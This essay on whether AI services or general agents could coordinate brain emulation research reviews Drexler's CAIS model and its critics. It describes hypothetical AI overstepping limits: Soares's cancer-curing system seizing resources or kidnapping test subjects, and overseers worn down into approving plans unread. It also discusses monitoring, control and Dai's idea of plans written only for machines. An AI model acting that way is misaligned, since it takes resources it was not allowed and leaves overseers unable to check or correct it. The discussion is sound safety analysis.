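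Discovery could matter more than data or physical work. Most existing brain models keep their connections fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories. To model learning, researchers need to know how each type of neuron changes over hours and days, and almost nobody is working on this at the necessary scale. djbinder estimates that a million measurements on lab-grown neurons would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not say how many are needed. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows which biological details an emulation has to include. A superintelligent AI might settle such questions with fewer experiments, but djbinder assumes this without showing it.

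The essay gives no separate figure for coordination. The AI in its scenario would presumably take over much of the integration, proofreading and experimental design, so how much each contributes cannot be determined from the gap between the two timelines. djbinder also guesses that if AGI were 20 years away, everything the field did in the meantime would shorten the later work by only three months. If that is right, fast AI work could replace most of today's research, but the estimate does not separate time lost between laboratories from time spent on hard scientific problems.

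Supporters of the data view still think coordination matters. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a pipeline with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". He mainly blames the physical handling of tissue, but also cites the need to integrate disciplines and the years of hands-on practice people require. Zanichelli and colleagues want new research organisations because academic laboratories may not be suited to large coordinated projects.

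Poor coordination can also lengthen the physical work. Chemistry sets the minimum length of one round of scanning and testing, but people decide what each round measures. If the staining team does not know which molecules the modellers need, the project may have to prepare and scan another brain. The zebrafish group's hundreds of attempts show how much the number of rounds can matter, although the published accounts do not give the number that failed for technical reasons or the number that better planning could have prevented.

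## The view that bounded AI services can do the integrating

On both earlier views, people decide what each round of scanning and testing should measure. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), AI systems could do much of that work, though no single system would do all of it or set its own goals. A brain emulation program could then speed up integration while people still chose its aims.

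Drexler set out the AI services model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from what AI systems do for their users, such as translating text or recognising images. He calls each of these a service, and a typical service performs a bounded task. Many writers on AI safety had instead expected advanced AI to arrive as an "AGI agent", a single system that can do any task, improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

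Drexler argues that bounded AI services could add up to general intelligence. If AI can gradually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI development, such as designing training methods and running tests. AI systems will then be able to build new services on request, and a collection that can always add the missing service can eventually do whatever a general agent could. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he condensed this to "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

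The model allows for agents if each has a defined task. Drexler objects to agents that develop new abilities internally, where nobody can inspect them. Under CAIS, the system that builds a tracing program is separate from the program, which stays fixed while people test and use it. The slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that Drexler thought AI development already worked this way and that continuing this way would be safer.

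### Coordination as a service

Organisations divide work among specialists and so achieve more than any one person can. Drexler's example is a business that needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Someone also has to coordinate these tasks, and he argues that the knowledge this requires overlaps only a little with the knowledge needed for each task. On this argument, coordination is a speciality like the others, and an AI service can provide it.

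He points to the same pattern inside a neural network. A 2017 translation system contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a managing component that sent each sentence fragment to a few of them. The experts developed specialities in grammar and meaning during training. But this is weak evidence about a research program, because training adjusted the managing component and the experts together, using the same correct translations. The tools of brain emulation come from separate groups, and nobody has a correct emulation to train them against.

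Brain emulation also casts doubt on the claim of limited overlap. A coordinator who knew only schedules and file formats could not have set the tolerance for synapse detection in Yad and Nabila's fly networks, because the tolerance depended on how the modeller trained the networks. Drexler (2025) suggests an answer in *Orchestrating Intelligence*: a coordinating model needs to know what to ask for, and can leave most of the detailed knowledge to others. It could ask a modelling service to change the connection strengths by 1% and report how much the error grows. The result of this bounded task would help set the tolerance, but the coordinator would still need to understand enough about both stages to ask for it.

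### Matching tasks to tools

A coordinating service also has to find the right tool for each task. Drexler proposes describing tasks and tools as vectors, or lists of numbers, in a shared "task space". Suppose a program needs to trace neurons in mouse tissue that chemists have swollen for a light microscope. The request becomes a vector q, which encodes the kind of task, the tissue, the output required and limits such as speed. Each tool has a vector k, and one common way to compare them is cosine similarity:

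similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

Here q · k is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |k| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for two random vectors with many entries. The service picks the tool with the highest score. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, so a large catalogue would not be a problem.

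He pictures each service as a tile that covers the tasks it can do. A request that no tile covers goes to a slower service that uses more resources to train a new tool. If that service cannot handle it, the request goes to a broader one that searches for new network designs and training methods. Li and colleagues did something similar by hand when they turned general models into proofreading tools.

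A high similarity score doesn't show that a tool's output is good enough for the next stage. Drexler suggests attaching performance measurements to the links between tasks and tools, and training the vectors so that distance predicts performance. This could work for measured properties, but a system that relied on FlyWire's high score for neuron volume would wrongly recommend its map to a modeller who needs the receiving sides of synapses.

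### Drexler's biomedical example

The part of the 2019 report closest to brain emulation concerns biomedical research. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer. The system might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnap people for tests, unless its instructions ruled these out. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole problem to one system. Research consists of many jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating resources and managing projects. Different AI systems could do each of them, including the managerial ones. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating even cancer research as a single task for one generic system to learn.

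Each job would have limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. Drexler expects systems for cancer biology to perform experiments "in particular laboratories", much as driving software controls particular cars. In brain emulation, a bounded integration task might be to combine one snapshot of a connectome with one set of transmitter predictions, using at most 1,000 hours of computing. The service would leave both sources unchanged and list every neuron on which they conflict. The list would have included APL, the fly neuron with conflicting transmitter labels in Minnick and colleagues' model.

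Drexler names the jobs that AI could take over and argues that specialisation suits them. He gives little detail about how a managing service would settle a scientific disagreement, and he does not work through a case like this, in which two services return conflicting results about the same cell.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

If AI systems did most of this work, human checking could become the slowest step. Drexler considers this problem for AI research, where competition might push developers to remove people to work faster. He distinguishes three ways people can be involved.

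A system that improves tracing software proposes a change, trains a new version, tests it and uses the result to choose the next change. Participation means acting inside this loop. If a person has to approve every change, the system waits for each answer. If each round takes an hour and each answer takes a day, 100 rounds take 2,500 hours instead of 100.

Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results from outside the loop. A scientist might decide that wrongly merging two neurons is ten times as bad as splitting one, and then score finished versions on new tissue. The system keeps working in the meantime and uses the scores when they arrive. Monitoring means watching what information and resources the system uses and what its products can do, so that someone can intervene if there is danger. Drexler concludes that developers can reduce participation to gain speed without giving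 up guidance or monitoring.

A brain emulation program could divide the roles like this:

| Role | Who | What they do | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Proofreaders and modellers | Approve each join between fragments; settle a disputed transmitter before the model runs | Yes |
| Guidance | The scientific director and experimenters | Choose which behaviours the model must reproduce; score each version against recordings | No |
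| Monitoring | A quality team and a safety officer | Recheck random samples; track spending and access to equipment; stop a run if necessary | Only if they intervene |

In connectomics, some people have already moved from participation to guidance. When Huang and colleagues let Autoproof attach small fragments without human approval, the proofreaders' past decisions still shaped the result, but the software no longer needed new ones. FlyWire's blind recheck of random neurons was a form of monitoring, although it was meant to check quality and Drexler is mainly concerned with safety.

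People's staying outside the loop works best when they can undo mistakes they find late. For example, a team can retrain a faulty tracing program, and FlyWire's editors can reverse a wrong merge.

### Where experiments fall

Drexler makes this argument only for basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and other components for building AI. He thinks this research can safely proceed without people in the loop because its products need not affect the world until someone builds an application with them. He expects many applications that do act on the world to need "extensive human involvement".

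Most neuroscience experiments also fall outside the argument because, although they are basic research, they act directly on animals, tissue and equipment. The argument does cover training tracing software on existing images. Fitting a brain model to a published connectome is not AI research, but it affects the world no more directly than training the software does, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

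Scanning preserved tissue is a harder case. It harms no living animal, but it destroys the sample, so a monitor who notices a missing stain afterwards is too late. Someone therefore has to check the staining plan before the scan begins, which means participating in the work as well as monitoring it. The delay may be worth accepting, since an extra day of checking is short compared with the weeks or months that djbinder expects each round of mouse trials to take.

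The biomedical section of the 2019 report supports a cautious reading. Drexler says that decisions about investing resources, experiments on living organisms, and clinical use need strong human oversight. Ethics, law, and institutional rules usually require it. He calls this oversight "not optional (it is part of the task)", so he does not treat it as a delay for AI to remove, though AI could make it more efficient. One service could describe a research plan's expected consequences for people, and another could predict which parts they would object to, so that reviewers spend their time on those.

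Drexler does not specify whether the overseers have to approve each step, which would greatly affect the program's speed. Suppose a system chooses which images to show a mouse while it records from the brain. An ethics committee could review every image, or it could approve a protocol in advance, with a fixed number of animals and a list of permitted procedures, and let the system choose images within those limits. Advance approval fits Drexler's idea of a bounded task and replaces thousands of waits with one. It saves less time if the results keep requiring new procedures, because each one needs another approval.

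A successful human emulation would require a different kind of oversight, because starting or stopping it during software testing might affect a person. Drexler includes emulations of human beings among the computational systems that people should perhaps regard as persons, and warns of grave harm if they don't.

### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Leaders might also give up control voluntarily if they feared falling behind rivals who let AI decide. Drexler expects this for tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a slow response can mean a loss. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and quality matters more than speed.

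Drexler's main reason for thinking that leaders need not hand over final decisions is that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. A leader can then get most of the benefit of the system's judgement and still make the choice. A strategy can also include fast responses that people approved in advance. He gives the example of US nuclear planning, which took decades but allows for a very rapid counterstrike. Handing over the final choice would therefore add little and bring a growing risk that the system's goals differ from its owners' goals. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

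In brain emulation, refocusing a microscope overnight is a tactical decision, while choosing between a mouse and a zebrafish, or deciding whether the evidence justifies scanning a human brain, is strategic. A rival is unlikely to win such a project by making the strategic choices a week earlier, so Drexler's argument is fairly persuasive here.

Much of integration consists of small decisions, such as setting error tolerances and choosing between conflicting labels. Each is small enough to delegate, but there are so many that waiting for a person to make them could cause a serious delay. Together they may also determine what the program finds. Drexler's argument gives specialists little reason to keep making these decisions themselves, though it does give leaders a reason to keep the few large ones.

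The argument also depends on people being able to judge the options they receive. Drexler writes that a leader short of time could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make a quick gut choice. That leader would keep formal authority, but the system that wrote the menu would have made most of the decision. This risk is greater in brain emulation because the field is small and few people could tell when a good option was missing.

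### The foundation-model objection

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Since then, developers have increasingly built services on foundation models, large models trained once on general data and then adapted to many tasks. The 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that this shift changes how automation will spread and who will control it.

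The essay explains the economics with invented figures. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would then automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to a task costs another $1 billion. The total for n tasks falls from n trillion dollars to

$999 billion + n × $1 billion.

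The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each further task costs a thousandth of that, so eight tasks cost about $1 trillion instead of $8 trillion. Automation would spread quickly from almost nothing to almost everything, whereas the essay's reading of CAIS implied gradual expansion.

Only a few firms could afford to train base models, so most services would be built on a handful of systems and could share the same flaws. Drexler's safety argument relies on independent AI systems checking one another, so shared flaws would weaken it. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1%, but that figure would rise to 10% if they had a common base model and exactly the same blind spots. A brain emulation program could face this problem if its proofreading, modelling and reviewing services all came from one foundation model.

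The essay still predicts that specialised models will survive, because a large general model costs more to run. Developers can adapt the general model to a task and then compress it. Translation might need only a small model, while a chief executive's job might benefit from as much generality as possible. By this reasoning, a narrow model would trace neurons and a more general one would do the integrating.

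Readers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, disagreed about how much the objection weakens CAIS. One commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that the field had already moved towards unified systems, since all copies of GPT-4 shared memories and, largely, values. The essay's author answered that GPT-4 was still "just a bounded service" and did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole CAIS ecosystem on one floor of the AI company DeepMind, which would mean that concentration in a few firms doesn't contradict the model.

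### Drexler's reply

In his own 2023 review of the report, Drexler accepted that language models had surprised him, because a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. But he argued that "generality facilitates specialization", because a base model that has already learned more is easier to adapt to a focused job. Li and colleagues' experiment is consistent with both views. They easily adapted general models to proofreading, as the objection predicts, and the result was a set of narrow tools.

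Drexler also softened two of his 2019 arguments, that general agents offered no compelling value and that they would be more complex to build than services. By 2023 he thought that language models made such agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He said this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened the argument from complexity. He still knew of no persuasive case that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised set of task-focused ones. He pointed out that developers can use training and prompts to make copies of a model differ, but he did not show that this removes the shared blind spots the copies inherit.

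In his review, he skipped the report's sections on biomedical research and strategic decisions, which bear most closely on a brain emulation program. But he predicted that the most versatile services would interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models. These services would come to act as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", although he expected their structure to make them easier to direct and monitor.

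In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler develops this prediction by describing generality as a speciality of its own, in which large models interpret the request, keep track of the context and delegate to smaller models that specialize in one subject. He supports this with a calculation about training compute. The compute required grows with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) multiplied by the amount of training data, and the best amount of data grows with the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The compute used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each, or (500/5)² = 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters in total.

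Drexler explains why companies would have built large general models first if specialisation is so cheap. Creating many specialised models requires experts from different fields to work together, and capital was cheaper than "time, knowledge, and human coordination". On this account, companies had already moved towards more general AI to avoid having to coordinate people. He thinks this barrier to specialisation is now falling because AI can help experts train specialised models and can coordinate the results. He mentions Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools. For the wider claim that industry had adopted such systems, he relied on an AI-written summary that he had not checked and told readers not to cite as fact.

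In Drexler's recent designs, people keep the central choices. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) divides a large project into four jobs. If this division were applied to brain emulation, competing AI models would propose the next experiments and criticise one another's proposals. The scientific director would choose a plan with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents would carry it out within a budget and schedule, with laboratory staff where necessary. Further systems would monitor progress and report to people, who could change the plan. The director's choice is the only point where the work regularly waits for a person.

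In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler keeps this division and argues that even the largest projects do not need "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives". He also predicts that AI will often overcome bottlenecks, sometimes by "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". People running a program under time pressure might see a slow review committee as one of these organisations, although Drexler's biomedical example treats the committee's work as part of the task.

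Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks Drexler's basic forecast was right. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits him with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. This supports the model's account of how AI arrived, but it does not settle who will coordinate the services.

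Drexler has moved closer to his critics on that point. A language model that selects tools and directs other systems over many steps is a general agent, even when its assignment is bounded. He acknowledges that a model specialised in orchestration "could direct enormous AI resources" with few capabilities of its own. The remaining disagreement is about whether people will keep the assignment bounded. Critics such as Richard Ngo and Gwern Branwen argue that competition will push people to loosen it.

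## The view that competition favours general agents

The idea that advanced AI could advise while people act is older than Drexler's model. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a group that worked on making self-directed AI safe. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Such a tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data, and then explains the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all software, so they could leave out execution even in a very intelligent system.

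In a neuroscience laboratory, a tool would score possible next experiments and show the list to a scientist, while an agent would run the top-scoring one. Karnofsky said that a tool that needs new data to improve its scores should report what data it needs and why. He also expected developers to give the tool more freedom over time by skipping a human review once it was clear that the step worked as intended. A laboratory that did this could gradually turn a tool into an agent without deciding to build one.

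Some people had told Karnofsky that competing teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He replied that this called for security measures against reckless developers. By 2016 he was much more worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he recalled having guessed that experts had good reasons not to be concerned, probably including the distinction between tools and agents. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. This removes one reason for thinking that experts already accepted the proposal, though it does not refute the proposal itself.

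### Removing the slow human step

Security measures against reckless developers would not be enough if agents were also better at ordinary work. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they are, partly because they are faster. If a person overseeing a share-trading algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, an instance of Amdahl's law. The person's share of the delay grows as the software improves, so a firm may gain by removing the person even if the software's judgement is worse in some respects.

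People can also become a source of mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the software suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, sometimes as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare the openings.

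In brain research, the speed argument is most convincing for decisions made while an animal is in the apparatus. In some experiments, a laser activates chosen neurons in a mouse's brain while a microscope records how the others respond. If each trial takes one second and a scientist needs 30 seconds to approve the next one, 1,000 trials take more than eight and a half hours, compared with about 17 minutes without the approvals. The time saved is a good reason to let software choose the trials, but not the project.

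Chess is a poor guide to slower decisions of that kind. Every game ends with a result, so players could see when their own choices began to lose them games. A team that overrides a transmitter label may learn only months later, if at all, whether it was right. It also has no opponent to exploit a day's delay.

Brain emulation laboratories might still feel the pressure, because they are short of people. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that the workload is leading the overseers to approve decisions without scrutiny. A field with fewer than 500 specialists could reach the same point even without rivals, if its tools produced more decisions than the specialists had time to consider.

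An agent also gives its user less of an advantage when everyone can buy the same one. A commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* imagines Drexler telling people who set a language model to make money by itself that a million others can give it the same instruction. Any real advantage would then have to come from something the user already has, such as a well-built system or specialist knowledge. In brain emulation, that would be a laboratory's own recordings, tissue and equipment. A commercial agent would not put a laboratory ahead of others using the same agent, but a laboratory without one could fall behind.

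Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain because users want results rather than advice. This is plausible for scientists who want a finished connectome, but less so for those who want to understand how a circuit works, since an agent cannot do the understanding for them.

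### Choosing data, computation and experiments

Gwern gives more weight to his other argument, that systems able to act are also better at learning. Some data are much more informative than others, and some problems need more computation. A system that can choose its data and how much computation to use on each problem should learn more from the same resources. A tracing network could use more computation on blurred membranes than on clear ones, send proofreaders the joins with the lowest confidence scores, and test changes to its own design. In the laser experiment, a system could choose which neurons to activate next.

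In the simplest case, choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose a researcher wants to find the laser power at which a neuron starts to fire, to within 1% of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced settings takes about 100 trials. If the researcher instead tests the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that must contain the threshold, and so on, seven trials are enough, because seven halvings divide the range into 128 parts. For an error of ε, the number of trials grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Real neurons respond unreliably, so the researcher would have to repeat each test, which would reduce the savings.

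*Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker et al., 2024) describes a method of this kind for the laser experiment. The software chooses which groups of neurons to activate so that the responses will be most useful for fitting a model of the whole population's activity. Wagenmaker and colleagues demonstrated it on recordings from mouse motor cortex and on synthetic data. In some cases, the model reached a given accuracy with half as much data.

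The method relies on neurons' tendency to vary together in a limited number of patterns. A linear model that predicts each neuron's next activity from the present activity of all n neurons needs n² weights, or 250,000 for 500 neurons. If ten patterns explain the activity, the matrix of weights has rank ten, and about 10,000 numbers determine it. The software can then choose stimulations that reveal those patterns instead of testing each neuron separately. Halving the data needed would be valuable because the field's main shortage is recordings from living brains.

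The same example shows that Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. The software that Wagenmaker and colleagues built chooses its own stimulations, but it is a narrow tool because it does one kind of task, inside one experiment, for a purpose that scientists set. Gwern's evidence supports giving tools more choice over their data, which scientists can do without handing integration to a general agent.

Rohin Shah makes a related point in defence of CAIS in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He explains that separate research services can improve the components of other services, which then improve the research services, so a system can get better without improving itself. In a brain emulation program, the tracing network could do nothing but trace while one service selects its training images and another redesigns it.

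Gwern could answer that each of these services would optimise its own step and miss the effects on later ones. He cites YouTube, which replaced software that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Scientists face a similar choice when an experiment reveals little by itself but makes later experiments possible. Staining tissue for one more molecule, for example, may be useful only if someone plans to model that molecule a year later.

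Planning a year of research is much harder to learn by trial and error than choosing the next stimulation. Gwern reasons that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, but that it needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. AlphaGo got the data it needed to surpass human Go players by playing against itself. A research project that scanned a mouse brain, built a model and checked the model's behaviour every two months would get six results a year, and djbinder considers that pace optimistic. An agent would therefore have to rely mostly on knowledge gained elsewhere, as human scientists do.

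The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that tools and agents will specialise instead of competing. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he describes a language model as a source of intelligence that is not itself an agent, although a user can prompt it to act like one. Many agents with different goals can draw on the same model. Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to build the chatbot model GPT-3.5 went into predicting text rather than making it a useful assistant. He does not deny that people will build agents, or insist that people must always stay in the loop.

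Barak's estimate is for a 2023 chatbot, and developers may divide the computation very differently in today's agents. The larger problem for brain emulation is that his argument addresses where an agent's intelligence comes from, but not who decides whether to trust a synapse detector or scan another mouse. A thin layer of agency on top of a predictive model could still make all those decisions. He does give a reason to expect many such agents with competing goals rather than one that dominates.

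### Ngo's case against separate services

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several months of conversations with Drexler. He largely accepts that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before any single system can do nearly everything. He also thinks a world of services would be less likely to end in catastrophe than one with unified agents. But he argues that services will not stay separate under competition.

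Ngo observes that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an AI system may have parts, but he objects to requiring people to specify what each part does, or even understand it, because systems that learn their own internal organisation already do better on simpler tasks.

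Brain emulation includes some work that splits cleanly into separate tasks and some that doesn't. FlyWire and the model by Shiu and colleagues showed that tracing neurons can be separated from running a spiking network. Setting the tolerance for synapse errors in Yad and Nabila's fly networks did not split this way, because it required someone who understood both stages.

Ngo adds that services with similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. Settling a dispute over which transmitter a neuron uses, choosing stains and deciding which behaviours to test all require broad knowledge of neuroscience. Three separate services would each have to learn it, whereas one system could learn it once and take on further tasks without retraining.

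Shah agrees with much of this. He expects collections of services to arrive first, but thinks more integrated systems will gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grow. His main reason is that systems trained end to end have overtaken designs made of separate parts in computer vision and language processing. In end-to-end training, developers adjust a whole system together to improve its final output.

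No one can yet train a whole brain emulation pipeline in this way, because no one has a correct emulation to compare the output with. Researchers who have both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same brain could conceivably do a partial version, adjusting the tracing software according to how well the resulting model predicts the recordings. A commenter under Shah's summary proposed something similar for language services, with a shared language model that learns from errors in the services that use it. Shah replied that the model's internal representations would become more specialised and harder for people to interpret. In connectomics, the tracing software might start producing whatever makes the later model fit best instead of neurons that a proofreader can check. A published accuracy score for the software would then be of little use to other groups.

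### An overseer for the other services

A program made of separate services still needs something to combine them. Ngo expects people to lose this job when they can no longer improve on the results. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who cannot improve either the strategy that one AI system recommends or the way another carries it out. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts, possibly with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

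Shah thinks that people can keep important decisions without losing much time. AI advisers would do most of the thinking, and a person would only check that the result made sense, much as Shah follows Google Maps unless it sends him down a closed road. Ngo replies that the AI system would then be acting like today's chief executives, and the people like boards of directors. Whether a scientific director was still taking part in the science would depend on how often they sent plans back. A director who approved every plan would only have the power to stop the work.

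Ngo argues that whatever combines the services will need a broad understanding of the world and will have to work over long periods to carry out complex plans and monitor the results. Developers can train many services to pursue only their immediate tasks, but he doubts that this would work for a service that allocates all the others. If such an overseer pursued goals of its own, it would be dangerous because it could use the whole range of services to achieve them.

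An overseer for brain emulation would fit this description fairly well. It would have to connect a staining decision with a modelling failure many months later. It could control microscopes, computing budgets and orders to suppliers, so a mistaken goal could waste animals and money long before it threatened anyone outside the project. Ngo's argument shows that the overseer's own goals would matter more if it formed any, but not that it would form them.

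The AI safety writer Wei Dai doubts that building such a system would take much work once good services exist. In the comments on Shah's summary, he asks why someone could not link a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. Shah answers that this system would be easier to control than an agent trained as a whole to pursue a long-term goal. People could read the plan before the other service carried it out, or check it with a model of human approval. The system's aim would also depend on what they asked the planner to do. Shah concedes that this does not clearly solve any major problem.

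A scientist reading a plan for brain emulation would have to notice omissions as well as errors. A plan to scan a fly brain might list sensible stains and a reasonable budget but leave out any way to detect electrical synapses. The giant fibre's signal would then fail in the model, as it did for Minnick and colleagues. An expert on how flies escape would probably catch the omission, but a manager might not. Dai also expects someone in a hurry to remove the part of the planner that makes plans readable and have the planner write directly for machines.

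Peter McCluskey, another reviewer of Drexler's report, thinks that breaking the problem of curing cancer into narrower goals and having people check each one might delay a cure by hours or by months (quoted in Robin Hanson, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, 2019). He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found the cancer example close enough to be "unsettling". A few months would matter far less to a brain emulation program expected to take decades, unless checks at every stage added up to years.

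### Strong services, weak services

Ngo sums up his case as a dilemma. He thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.

Today's brain emulation tools are fairly weak. Combining them has been slow when the work required judgement about error and biology, though Eon's team of five showed that it can be quick when only working software is needed. The difficulty Ngo predicts is therefore real but concentrated in a few jobs. It is also hard to find a single general system that competes with people using narrow tools. In Li and colleagues' tests, small networks trained for proofreading beat general models that had seen no examples, so a general agent would do well to use the same narrow tools. The practical comparison is therefore between people using those tools and an agent using them.

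The other half of the dilemma does not apply to every powerful service. A tracing network that never made a mistake would be extremely powerful in one sense, but it could only label neurons in images, and it would be easier to trust than today's networks. A service becomes harder to make safe when it can take more kinds of action or plan further ahead. One that chose experiments, spent the budget and changed other services' settings would be much harder to check, even if its decisions were usually better than a scientist's.

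Drexler's solution is to keep the powerful services bounded. For example, an integration service would only list the conflicts between two datasets. This works if people have time to settle the conflicts. If the list has thousands of entries, they will want a stronger service to settle most of them, and they will again have the problem of checking that service.

### How large the units of work will be

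Hanson, an economist, thinks the dispute is about "lumpiness", or how much work it is most efficient to keep in a single unit. He notes that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them. They disagree about whether efficiency will produce services so large that most of the important work happens inside them.

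Hanson compares this with the prediction, which he attributes to Marx and Engels, that capitalism would merge each industry into one giant firm. Economists now explain the size of firms partly by what companies make themselves and what they buy. Making something in-house is usually better when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks AI safety writers ignore this evidence and underestimate how difficult it is to build large software systems without internal structure. Today's best machine-learning systems already have a lot of structure, and he expects larger ones to need more.

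The 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* expects foundation models to bring one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted, although it calls the degree of suddenness debatable. That forecast is about an advance that makes many kinds of automation possible at once, so it is a weaker objection to Hanson's 2019 essay, which is about the size of tasks. A single foundation model can supply tracing, modelling and reviewing services that still work separately.

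Hanson's test gives mixed results for brain emulation. Microscope images are easy to obtain from outside. FlyWire used a set that another laboratory had released, and did not need that laboratory to help plan the map. Judgements about which errors a model can tolerate are much harder to specify in a contract, which may help explain why most of the researchers behind the fly brain model were also FlyWire authors. By Hanson's reasoning, tracing and imaging could remain small services, while the decisions that connect them would tend to be made by a single group or system. Today, people who know one another's work make those decisions. A general agent could replace them while the tools they use remained separate.

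### Use, integration and open-ended goals

Critics of CAIS often switch between claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that people will use agents. Gwern's examples support it, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes it. Barak does not argue against it, and Drexler wrote in 2023 that his own model allows for dangerous superhuman agents, which might be easy to create and even impossible to prevent.

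A stronger claim is that agents will do the integrating. Speed alone does not establish this, since a narrow tool can choose laser stimulations without a scientist's approval. The claim also depends on Ngo's point that some judgements span several stages and need broad knowledge. Evidence from fly models supports his point for judgements about error tolerances and conflicting data. Drexler comes close to accepting the claim when he later describes an orchestrating model, although he wants people to choose the overall plan.

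The claim that the integrator will pursue open-ended goals is stronger still, and depends on more than integration. Shah expects integrated systems to replace modular ones, but thinks they could still specialise in bounded tasks and would not necessarily search for long-term plans. He worries, though, that training might produce a system with an internal goal its developers never intended. Ngo expects agents with unbounded goals to overtake services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. Someone would have to build such an agent first, and a research program has no obvious need for one.

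A long assignment can still be bounded. A program might ask an agent to emulate one mouse, reproduce 20 named behaviours, spend no more than $200 million and stop after ten years. This assignment would require the long plans Ngo describes, but it has a definite end, unlike an instruction to advance brain emulation as far as possible or to stay ahead of other laboratories.

The boundary could weaken gradually even without such an instruction. At the end of each assignment, the agent might recommend the next one, and a director with little time might approve it. After ten renewals, every task would have been bounded, but the agent would have chosen the direction of the whole program. Karnofsky's proposal to drop reviews that seem to work could lead to the same result. A program could guard against this by having people who did not work with the agent write each new assignment, though this would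 bring back some of the delay the agent was meant to remove.

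## How much time faster tools save when people must join the results

The case for letting an agent integrate the results depends on how much delay people cause. Amdahl's law, which Gwern applies to share trading, gives a first estimate. It describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up.

Let T be the time the job takes now, p the share of that time that a new tool speeds up, and s the factor by which the tool speeds it up. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster part takes pT/s. The speed-up S of the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

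S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p). Gwern writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The correct limit is 11%, because the job then takes 90% of the old time and 1/0.9 is 1.11.

### An invented 40-year program

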